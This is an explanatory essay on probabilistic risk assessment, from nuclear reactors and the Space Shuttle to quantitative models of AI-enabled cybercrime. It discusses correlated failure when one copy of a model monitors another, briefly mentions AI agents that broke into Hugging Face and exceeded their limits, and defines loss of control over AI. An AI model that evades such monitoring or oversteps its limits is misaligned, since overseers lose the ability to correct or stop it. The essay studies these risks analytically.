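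Many engineers instead define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, which TU Delft's textbook *Definition of Risk* calls an often-used definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. Suppose one factory has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000. Both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) similarly argues that an average is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to extreme losses.

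Here is the list for a third invented factory, in order of severity.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0111 |
| Explosion | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0011 |
| Toxic cloud | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Kaplan and Garrick plotted the last column against the number of deaths and called the result a risk curve. The single product for this factory, 0.12 deaths a year, doesn't show that five-sixths of it comes from an accident expected once in 10,000 years. The curve does, but it can make comparisons harder. If the curves for two factories cross, neither factory is simply the riskier one.

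Analysts are seldom sure of the likelihoods, so Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single curve with a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. They used "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. An analyst might think the toxic cloud's frequency is about 1 in 10,000 a year but be only 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. The curves are far apart when the analyst knows little.

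Risk analysts call uncertainty from chance variation "aleatory" and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic". Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. A gambler who knows that the die is fair has only aleatory uncertainty about the next throw. If the die might be loaded, the gambler also has epistemic uncertainty about the odds.

### Event trees, fault trees and shared causes

A hypothetical power station loses its connection to the grid once every ten years on average. It then needs at least one of two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps, and each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. To draw an event tree, an analyst starts with the loss of the grid, which engineers call the initiating event, and works forward in time. The tree branches wherever a safeguard can succeed or fail.

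| Path through the tree | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| First generator starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| First fails, second starts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

By this calculation, the station loses its cooling once in 100,000 years. But the last row is correct only if the second generator is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. In general, the chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*. To find that second number, the analyst needs to know why generators fail.

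A fault tree is a diagram for calculating this probability. The analyst starts with the failure, called the top event, and traces it back to its causes, which are connected by OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all of them have to occur. Suppose that a generator fails to start if its battery is dead (0.5% of attempts), its starter motor jams (0.4%) or its fuel is contaminated (0.1%). These add up to the original 1%. Each generator has its own battery and starter, but both generators draw fuel from the same tank.

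The analyst then lists the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of faults that cause the top event but would not if any one fault were removed. Contaminated fuel is a minimal cut set on its own because it stops both generators, so contaminated fuel plus a dead battery is not minimal. The other four minimal cut sets each pair a battery or starter fault in one generator with a battery or starter fault in the other.

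The chance of contaminated fuel is 0.001, and the four pairs together have a chance of 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. Their sum is 0.00108. This slightly overcounts, because two cut sets can occur at once, but the error is tiny when the probabilities are small. Multiplying by the 0.1 grid failures a year gives a frequency of about 0.00011 a year, or once in roughly 9,000 years, which is eleven times the estimate that assumed independence. Contaminated fuel causes 10% of each generator's failures but over 90% of the cases in which both fail.

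Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A flood, an earthquake or a technician who makes the same mistake on both machines would have a similar effect. Common causes also change which improvements are worth paying for. A third generator would make the station 100 times safer if failures were independent, but would reduce the accident frequency by only about 7% if it drew on the same tank. Two generators with separate tanks and separately supplied fuel would bring the frequency back to about 0.00001, provided that they shared no other weakness.

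Trees also simplify how equipment behaves. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a real valve may leak instead of being simply open or closed, and that asking only whether a fire starts does not represent it well. A complete tree for a reactor could have billions of paths, so analysts have to decide which to leave out.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Analysts rarely know the exact values of the inputs to an accident frequency calculation. Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, argued that they should replace single numbers with probability distributions and calculate with those. Monte Carlo simulation is a common way to do this. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the calculated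 frequency is.

For the power station, suppose that the analyst's middle estimate for grid failures is 0.1 a year, with a 90% range of 0.033 to 0.3. The middle estimate for both generators failing is 0.00108, with a 90% range from a tenth to ten times that figure. If both distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the middle result is about 0.00011 accidents a year, and 90% of the results lie between 0.000008 and 0.0014. So the station might lose its cooling anywhere from once in 120,000 years to once in 700. The average result is 0.00036, more than three times the middle one, because a few very high results pull it up. An analyst asked for a single figure could reasonably give either the middle result or the average.

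The computer also has to draw the inputs in the right combinations. Suppose the analyst thinks this make of generator fails in either 0.2% or 1.8% of attempts, with equal confidence in each, for an average of 1%. If the program draws a separate value for each generator, the average chance that both fail is 0.0001, ignoring any shared fuel problem. But the two machines are identical, so if one is the unreliable kind, the other is too. Using the same draw for both raises the average to 0.000164. More draws can't correct for a shared fuel tank that the analyst left out of the tree.

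### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. An official study in 1957 had estimated how bad a reactor accident could be, but not its probability, which seemed impossible to calculate. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a government reactor safety adviser, had been nervous about the new project and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

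The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its critics objected so strongly that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which included past critics and defenders of the study. In September 1978 the group concluded that the method was sound but that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. It blamed a shortage of failure data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures.

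The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The study's treatment of failures with a common cause had probably made the reactors look too safe, but it had also not accounted for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis agreed in a television interview, *Nuclear Reactors* on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

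The NRC then withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, according to its policy statement. It also said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable, as quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Some in the industry did not accept the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were 13 times too small. So even people who thought reactors were safer than the study claimed agreed with Lewis that it understated the uncertainty.

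Critics also objected that no list of accidents could ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They would estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, using the fact that no such accident has occurred so far. They pointed out that the alternatives to nuclear power have unlisted scenarios too.

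This is a sensible way to treat the unknown, but it is of limited use when experience is short. Three hundred years without a melt are compatible with a frequency of up to about 1 in 100 for "other" accidents, which is 200 times the study's estimate for all core melts. Analysts can defend a much lower figure only if they have good reason to think their list is nearly complete. Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that the method could give high confidence that the probability of a melt was well below the limit set by experience. An older technology would have a longer record, so unforeseen accidents would be less likely.

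### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity reached the public.

The accident combined a transient (a disturbance to normal operation), a small loss of coolant and human error. The Reactor Safety Study had identified all three as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its probabilities were unreliable. It had already led to at least one repair, which addressed a check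 valve problem that was the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor.

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence about the probability itself. If the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years was 2.5%. If the figure was 12 times lower, as the industry's reply might suggest, that chance was 0.2%. One partial melt counts against both figures, and more strongly against the lower one. A single event is not enough to establish a better estimate.

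### The Space Shuttle

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that during the Apollo programme, a contractor used PRA to calculate that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely was less than 5%. NASA later landed astronauts in six of seven attempts. The calculation was far too pessimistic about the spacecraft that eventually flew, and it strengthened NASA's preference for careful design over numerical risk analysis.

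After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. However, Bryan O'Connor, who later directed NASA's Shuttle operations, gave the estimate before *Challenger* as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

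The engineers had better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which assumed the reliability they needed to demonstrate.

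Feynman also made a rough estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, that was 1 surprise in 500 engine missions. Other estimates of the engines' total failure probability varied much more:

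| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%, so the engineers' estimate fits the record well. The chance would have been 1 in 11,000 at O'Connor's figure of 1 in 10,000, and about one in a million at 1 in 100,000.

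The risk of a Shuttle flight changed over the programme. By the end, NASA had a full PRA of the Shuttle, with fault trees and event trees that analysts revised as they learned more. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used it to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps after the two accidents, and by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme. A news report reproduced on collectSPACE gives the early odds of disaster as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

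If the retrospective estimates are right, even the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about ten. The estimates imply an expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but NASA lost only one Shuttle. If the flights were independent, the chance of losing at most one was about 25%. The record is therefore compatible with the estimates but does little to confirm them.

The later estimates do not prove that a PRA in 1981 would have produced 1 in 9, because the analysts knew how both Shuttles had been lost. Kaplan and Garrick show how a risk estimate depends on what the assessor knows, using the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Unaware of the snake, he would have said it was safe to reach inside. NASA had already seen some of the evidence of danger. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket joints on earlier flights. Since the erosion had gone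 only a third as deep as a test seal could withstand, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. A fault tree would have helped only if the people filling it in had treated that erosion as a failure.

*Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how Shuttle managers in later years used the PRA to evaluate upgrades and support flight-readiness reviews. These uses were more modest than certifying the Shuttle as safe, and comparisons between risks mattered as much for them as the total risk.

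### Why use numbers at all

Organisations often rate risks as "low", "medium" or "high" instead. Paté-Cornell objects that such ratings tend to mix what experts know with what they fear or want. Managers also cannot use them to compare risks consistently, which matters when money for safety is limited. Perhaps most importantly, she objects that the ratings generally leave out dependencies between failures. Both generators in the example would be rated "very reliable" whether or not they shared a fuel tank, and nobody could calculate the factor of eleven from those ratings. She accepts qualitative judgement in emergencies, when a surgeon or pilot has to act at once.

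Numbers can also mislead. NASA managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a Shuttle on each launch did, and Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused the Reactor Safety Study's summary to judge whether reactors were acceptably safe. But critics can check a number in a way that they can't check a phrase like "very safe". Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

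Lewis and colleagues recommended that when data are poor, analysts should still use the trees to trace how accidents could happen, but should state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressed to quantify everything. They had more confidence in comparisons between accident sequences than in absolute probabilities. In the generator example, if the grid fails every year instead of every ten years, both estimates of the accident frequency rise tenfold, but the shared tank still makes an accident eleven times as likely. Comparisons are less reliable when the uncertain inputs affect only one of the options.

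### The conditions that make the method work

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) suits nuclear reactors because engineers know what parts a reactor contains and what each part is for, so they can define failures and trace their effects. The design also limits what each part can do. A pump can stop, leak or start at the wrong time, but it will not acquire a new function after installation. Engineers can never list every possible accident, but they have some basis for judging which omissions matter.

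Engineers also need failure data for the parts. Paté-Cornell would use records from the system itself where they exist, then records of similar equipment, tests, engineering models and expert judgement. Designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, could learn from the reactors in US Navy submarines. Data from another system are useful only if the conditions are similar enough, and Lewis and colleagues questioned whether some 2,000 reactor-years of naval experience applied to commercial plants.

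Repeated operation lets engineers correct their estimates. Aircraft, reactors and rockets run many times under similar conditions, so engineers see small failures and near misses long before they see many disasters. This was only partly true of the Shuttle, which flew 135 times in 30 years and which NASA kept changing. Engineers had also put its main engine together all at once, with relatively little testing of the separate parts, which Feynman thought made faults harder to find and fix.

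Advanced AI meets these conditions less well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not assemble today's models from parts that people have designed and can understand individually. An analyst cannot look up a failure rate for a model's "honesty" as an engineer can for a valve. The paper still proposes adapting fault trees and event trees to AI, which seems most promising for the safeguards around a model, such as access controls, monitoring software and human review. Developers can test these thousands of times, although test conditions may differ from real use.

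Common-cause failure is an obvious concern when a developer uses one copy of a model to do a task and another copy to check the result. If each copy misses a dangerous error 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both would miss it once in 10,000 cases. But the copies have the same training, so an input that misleads one may well mislead the other. If they always failed together, both would miss the error once in 100 cases. To find the true rate, the developer would have to measure how often both copies fail on the same case.

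## Quantitative models of harm from the misuse of AI

AI developers rarely calculate risk as nuclear engineers do. Most of them test what a model can do and add safeguards once it reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, whatever the estimated risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer who measures only capability cannot tell how much harm to expect, or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. The team, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, proposes a six-step method for estimating the harm itself, using trees and Monte Carlo simulation from engineering.

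### How small gains multiply

The assessors first choose their risk scenarios. For cyber attacks, they combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations, and keep a few that are plausible and mostly have precedents. They then break each scenario into four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

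The third step is to estimate these factors assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. The later steps are to estimate them again with AI, and the difference between the two sets of estimates is the uplift. Here is the whole calculation for an invented type of fraud.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 2.4% |
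| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $20.7 million |

Each factor rises by 20%, but the expected harm more than doubles, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Someone who tracked only the success rate might conclude that AI was making little difference. The success rate can compound in the same way, because an attack usually has several steps that must all work. If AI made each of four steps 10% more likely to succeed, the whole attack would be 46% more likely to succeed. Errors also multiply, so an assessor who overestimated all four factors by 20% would report about twice the true harm.

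*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine cyber scenarios. In one of them, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The paper estimates that, without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4% of attempts succeed, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, these attacks cause $102 million of harm a year.

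Four-fifths of that damage is the cost of recovery, and the rest is ransom. The data behind the ransom figure are poor. One security company put the average payment at about $550,000 and another at $2.73 million. Two sources indicated that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey suggested more than half. As a check, the authors calculated that the criminals would each earn about $210,000 a year before costs, which they considered plausible. If every ransomware criminal earned that much, payments worldwide would total roughly $600 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This is a reasonable test of the ransom estimate, but it doesn't test the estimate of recovery costs.

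### From test scores to uplift

Nobody has measured how much AI changes each of these factors. Trials like the one with biology novices would be the most direct way to find out, but they are expensive, they go out of date with each new model, and researchers cannot recruit government spies for them. The fourth step is therefore to choose indicators, which at present means benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, which consists of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that people had reported for a reward.

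The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts where data are missing. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. They asked each expert to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. The expert then estimated what the value of a factor would be if attackers had that model.

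Each answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range. An expert might say that there would be between 8 and 25 criminal groups, most likely 12, with 80% confidence. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for a 90% interval, and letting them choose the confidence level is meant to reduce this error.

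The procedure takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario required 50 such answers from each expert, because it had ten factors and five difficulty levels. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine completed only the scenario about ransomware in smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five invented professionals. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

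In the sixth step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run takes all its values from the ranges of one randomly chosen expert, so it pairs a pessimist's estimate of the number of attackers with the same person's estimate of the damage.

To get a result for a real AI model, the assessors also have to convert its test score into "the hardest task it can solve". This is hard because models sometimes fail easy tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result the assessors could find came from a version of OpenAI's o3, which had found the flaws in five tasks. These ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on their scale of difficulty, where 1 is the easiest. The five ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the assessors treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed 12 of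 those 14 and solved three much harder ones. Those three might matter more to an attacker who needs only one way into a system.

### The results for nine scenarios

The estimated risk was higher with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from a higher success rate or greater damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts would raise the risk of arrest.

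The study included only scenarios in which its authors expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the result does not mean that AI has made seven-ninths of cyber crime worse. The largest increase was for amateurs who send fraudulent emails. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that AI helps to research victims and write personal messages. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, so the estimate depends much more on a language model's general judgement than on any measurement.

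In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The authors also found a more mundane explanation, that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline.

A narrower range can lower the average even if the most likely value goes up. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models use a distribution whose average is the lowest value, plus four times the most likely value, plus the highest value, all divided by six. Suppose that without AI there are between 1 and 100 attackers, most likely 10, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert then estimates between 5 and 20 attackers with AI, most likely 11, the average falls to 11.5. The most likely value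 has risen by 10%, but the calculated risk has roughly halved. It would therefore be unwise to conclude from these two scenarios that AI hinders spies or large-scale extortionists.

The detailed figures published for the ransomware attacks on smaller companies are the simulated experts' estimates, given with the lower and upper ends of the 90% interval.

| Quantity | Low end (5%) | Most likely | High end (95%) | High ÷ low |
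|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| **Total harm per year, AI of October 2025** | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion | 199 |
| **Total harm per year, AI that solves every task** | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion | 96 |

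The first four rows are for the AI models of October 2025. The most likely total, $103 million, is close to the $102 million estimated without AI, but the two figures can't be compared directly to tell whether AI made a difference. The $102 million came from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. The paper measures uplift by comparing averages, which are well above the peak in a distribution like this one.

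The intervals are very wide, but Murray and colleagues explain that the method probably still underestimates the total damage when a few attacks cause most of it, because experts give ranges for average values and may not think about very rare disasters. For instance, if one successful attack in 10,000 spread out of control and cost $10 billion, it would add $1 million to the average damage per attack, more than doubling the estimate of $0.8 million. An expert thinking about typical ransomware cases could easily overlook such an attack.

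### Human and simulated experts

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. At least some experts were therefore probably overconfident, although this check can't establish who was right, because the whole group might be wrong. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for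 every level of AI capability.

The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, these differences could make the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but they are copies of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be. In some cases, the simulated experts estimated that attackers would benefit less from a more capable AI than from a less capable one.

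The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, but think the estimates can still help with comparisons, such as choosing which defences to improve first. This seems right for comparisons between the steps of one attack, since these depend on probabilities, where human and simulated experts mostly agreed. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable. The ranking of the nine scenarios would not change if the simulated experts underestimated quantities by the same proportion in each, but only one scenario has a human estimate to compare with.

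### How quickly the inputs have aged

The estimates for "current" AI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score of 55% and o3's BountyBench score of 12.5%. The BountyBench score was already out of date because the public ranking did not include newer models, so the authors thought they had probably underestimated what attackers could do in October 2025.

AI models have since become much better at hacking. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. SaferAI's calculation uses benchmark scores, so an assessor cannot enter this rating into it. But the rating suggests that the October 2025 row is out of date and that the row for an AI that solves every task is probably closer to the present. In that row, the most likely harm is about 1.9 times as high.

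That row is also the last, so once a model has solved the hardest task on both benchmarks, further improvement doesn't change the estimate, even if it makes the model far more dangerous. SaferAI's method requires unsaturated benchmarks, on which the best scores are still well below the maximum. Updating the estimate would therefore require harder tests and another round of expert elicitation, which takes weeks or months. Developers may release another generation of models in that time. Simulated experts are attractive mainly because they can answer within hours, which makes it more important to find out why their estimates of quantities are so low.

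### Bands instead of exact figures

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment has proposed a different way to deal with poor data. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors should not try to give precise probabilities for events without a history. In their framework, called PRA for AI, assessors instead choose a probability band, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and a severity band. They then use a table called a risk matrix to convert each pair of bands into one of ten risk levels.

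To choose the likelihood band, an assessor can multiply the chance that the AI system has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses a system with that capability, and the chance that such misuse leads to harm. If these are 50%, 10% and 1 in 1,000, the result is 1 in 20,000. The assessor also writes down the evidence and assumptions behind each number, so that other people can challenge them.

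PRA for AI, the method of Wisakanto and her co-authors, covers more ground than SaferAI's. SaferAI starts from known attacks, and Murray and colleagues concede that this favours scenarios with precedents. In PRA for AI, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and of the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they trace how harm could follow, and then work backwards from possible harms to the features of the system that could cause them. This makes them more likely to think of harms without precedents, but it also produces a very long list of scenarios, which Murray and colleagues describe as potentially overwhelming.

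Risk matrices have well-known faults. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can give the same rating to very different risks, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. An invented matrix with tenfold bands shows how this happens:

| Risk | Probability per year | Probability band | Damage | Damage band | Expected harm per year |
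|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 0.1% to 1% | $90 million | $10 million to $100 million | $810,000 |
| B | 1.1% | 1% to 10% | $11 million | $10 million to $100 million | $121,000 |

Both risks are in the same damage band, but B is in the higher probability band, so the matrix ranks B above A even though the expected harm from A is almost seven times as large. Cox was especially critical of matrices where the more likely events are less severe. This pattern is common in AI misuse, where petty fraud happens daily and a catastrophic attack may never have happened.

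Even so, Cox's objection is weaker when the alternative is as uncertain as SaferAI's. Expected harm can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell of a matrix with tenfold bands, while SaferAI's 90% interval for ransomware attacks on smaller companies spans a factor of 199. An assessor who replaced that interval with a band would lose little precision, and nobody would mistake the band for a forecast. Bands do more damage when assessors use them to rank risks that are close together, or discard the underlying ranges after assigning a level. The ranges are worth keeping for ordinary cyber crime, where there are some data on payments and costs. For an unprecedented attack, assessors can probably defend nothing more precise than a band with written reasons.

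### Factors that rise and fall together

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a second proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds, the levels of likelihood and severity above which an activity is unacceptable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items pointing to it. Its advantages here are that analysts can represent causes that several factors share and can revise the whole estimate when new evidence arrives.

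Suppose analysts think AI is equally likely to be a great help to attackers or of little use to them, and that each group of attackers makes one attempt. If AI is a great help, 50 groups will attack and 15% will succeed, which gives 7.5 successful attacks. If it is of little use, 10 groups will attack and 1% will succeed, which gives 0.1. The average of the two cases is 3.8 successful attacks. Multiplying the average number of groups (30) by the average success rate (8%) gives only 2.4. This is too low because the number of groups and the success rate are high in the same case, as in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of agents.

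Investigators then find AI-written tools in many recent attacks. If the analysts give such a finding a probability of 60% in the first case and 20% in the second, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the first case from 50% to 75%. The expected number of successful attacks rises to about 5.7. In a network, this finding updates the estimates of both the number of groups and the success rate, so the analysts don't need to ask experts for new ones.

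SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simplified one in which each attack step depends only on the step before it and on one benchmark. This is enough to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, how success at one step changes the odds at any other. The network also does not connect the success rate to the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks would probably attract more criminals, in which case the estimated harm is too low.

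These links were left out to limit the number of estimates the experts had to make. An item that depends on ten yes-or-no causes can need a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and the nine human experts had already given 50 answers each for a much simpler diagram. Jackson and colleagues list this growth in the number of estimates as a main limitation of Bayesian networks, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts. Adding only the few links likely to matter most, such as the one between success and the number of attackers, seems a better use of the experts' time than trying to connect everything.

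### Missing baselines and the problem of validation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term and that researchers have not agreed on what it should mean. Their September 2026 paper lists questions that are still open, including which data to use, how to structure risk models and how to validate them.

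Any estimate of uplift needs a baseline figure for the world without AI, and that figure is becoming harder to obtain. Criminals do not report their failed attacks, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues mostly used data from the previous two or three years, assuming that few attackers had made much use of AI by then. As more attackers adopt AI, new crime statistics will include its effects, and assessors will have to keep using the older baseline even though attack methods and prices change every year.

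For a kind of attack that nobody has yet made, the baseline number of attackers is zero. Multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero, so assessors have to invent an absolute number instead of estimating a change. Biological attacks are almost this rare. Their rarity puts an upper limit on past risk but leaves few cases from which to estimate attempts, success rates or damage.

Assessors also need a way to check whether an estimate is right. SaferAI ran one small test of its review process. It secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them, then sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. Murray and colleagues report that the expert objected to all three false ones. So a competent reviewer can catch large errors in a baseline estimate, which can be compared with past experience. The test does not show that anyone could catch a similar error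 in an estimate of how much a future AI will help criminals.

A more demanding test would be to compare the predictions with actual losses. The authors suggest that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the annual statistics show no change, someone should review the model. A tenfold increase would be hard to miss, but ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a doubling, like the one in the invented fraud example above. In one company's surveys, the average ransom payment rose to 2.6 times its previous level in one year and fell by half in a later one.

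A failed prediction would also be easy to explain away, because SaferAI assumes that every attacker can use the AI without restrictions and that defenders do not respond. If only a quarter of the fraudsters in the first example could get past the AI's safeguards, and that quarter were otherwise typical, the expected harm would rise from $10 million to about $12.7 million instead of $20.7 million. Better defences could reduce it to below $10 million. An observer who saw no increase could not tell whether the experts had overestimated the AI's usefulness or the safeguards had worked.

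Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. Developers could estimate it partly from attempts to break their own safeguards, and security companies could record how often each step of an attack succeeds. Assessors would learn more from checking each of these predictions every year than from waiting for total losses to change, because a wrong prediction would show which factor needs correcting.

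## Probability estimates for loss of control over AI

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Analysts have no records of past cases to start from, whereas SaferAI could use records of past attacks when it estimated the harm from ransomware. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exceeded their limits, but people did not permanently lose control of them, and no AI system has taken lasting control away from people on a large scale. Analysts also lack a useful baseline, because without AI the risk is zero. The hazard itself, an AI system able to overpower the people trying to stop it, may not exist yet.

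Experience sets only a very weak upper limit on the annual probability of catastrophe. If that probability were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of people using capable AI agents for three years without a catastrophe. Even this limit assumes that future systems will resemble past ones. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistical analysis, but that most of the uncertainty about existential risks from AI comes from ignorance rather than chance.

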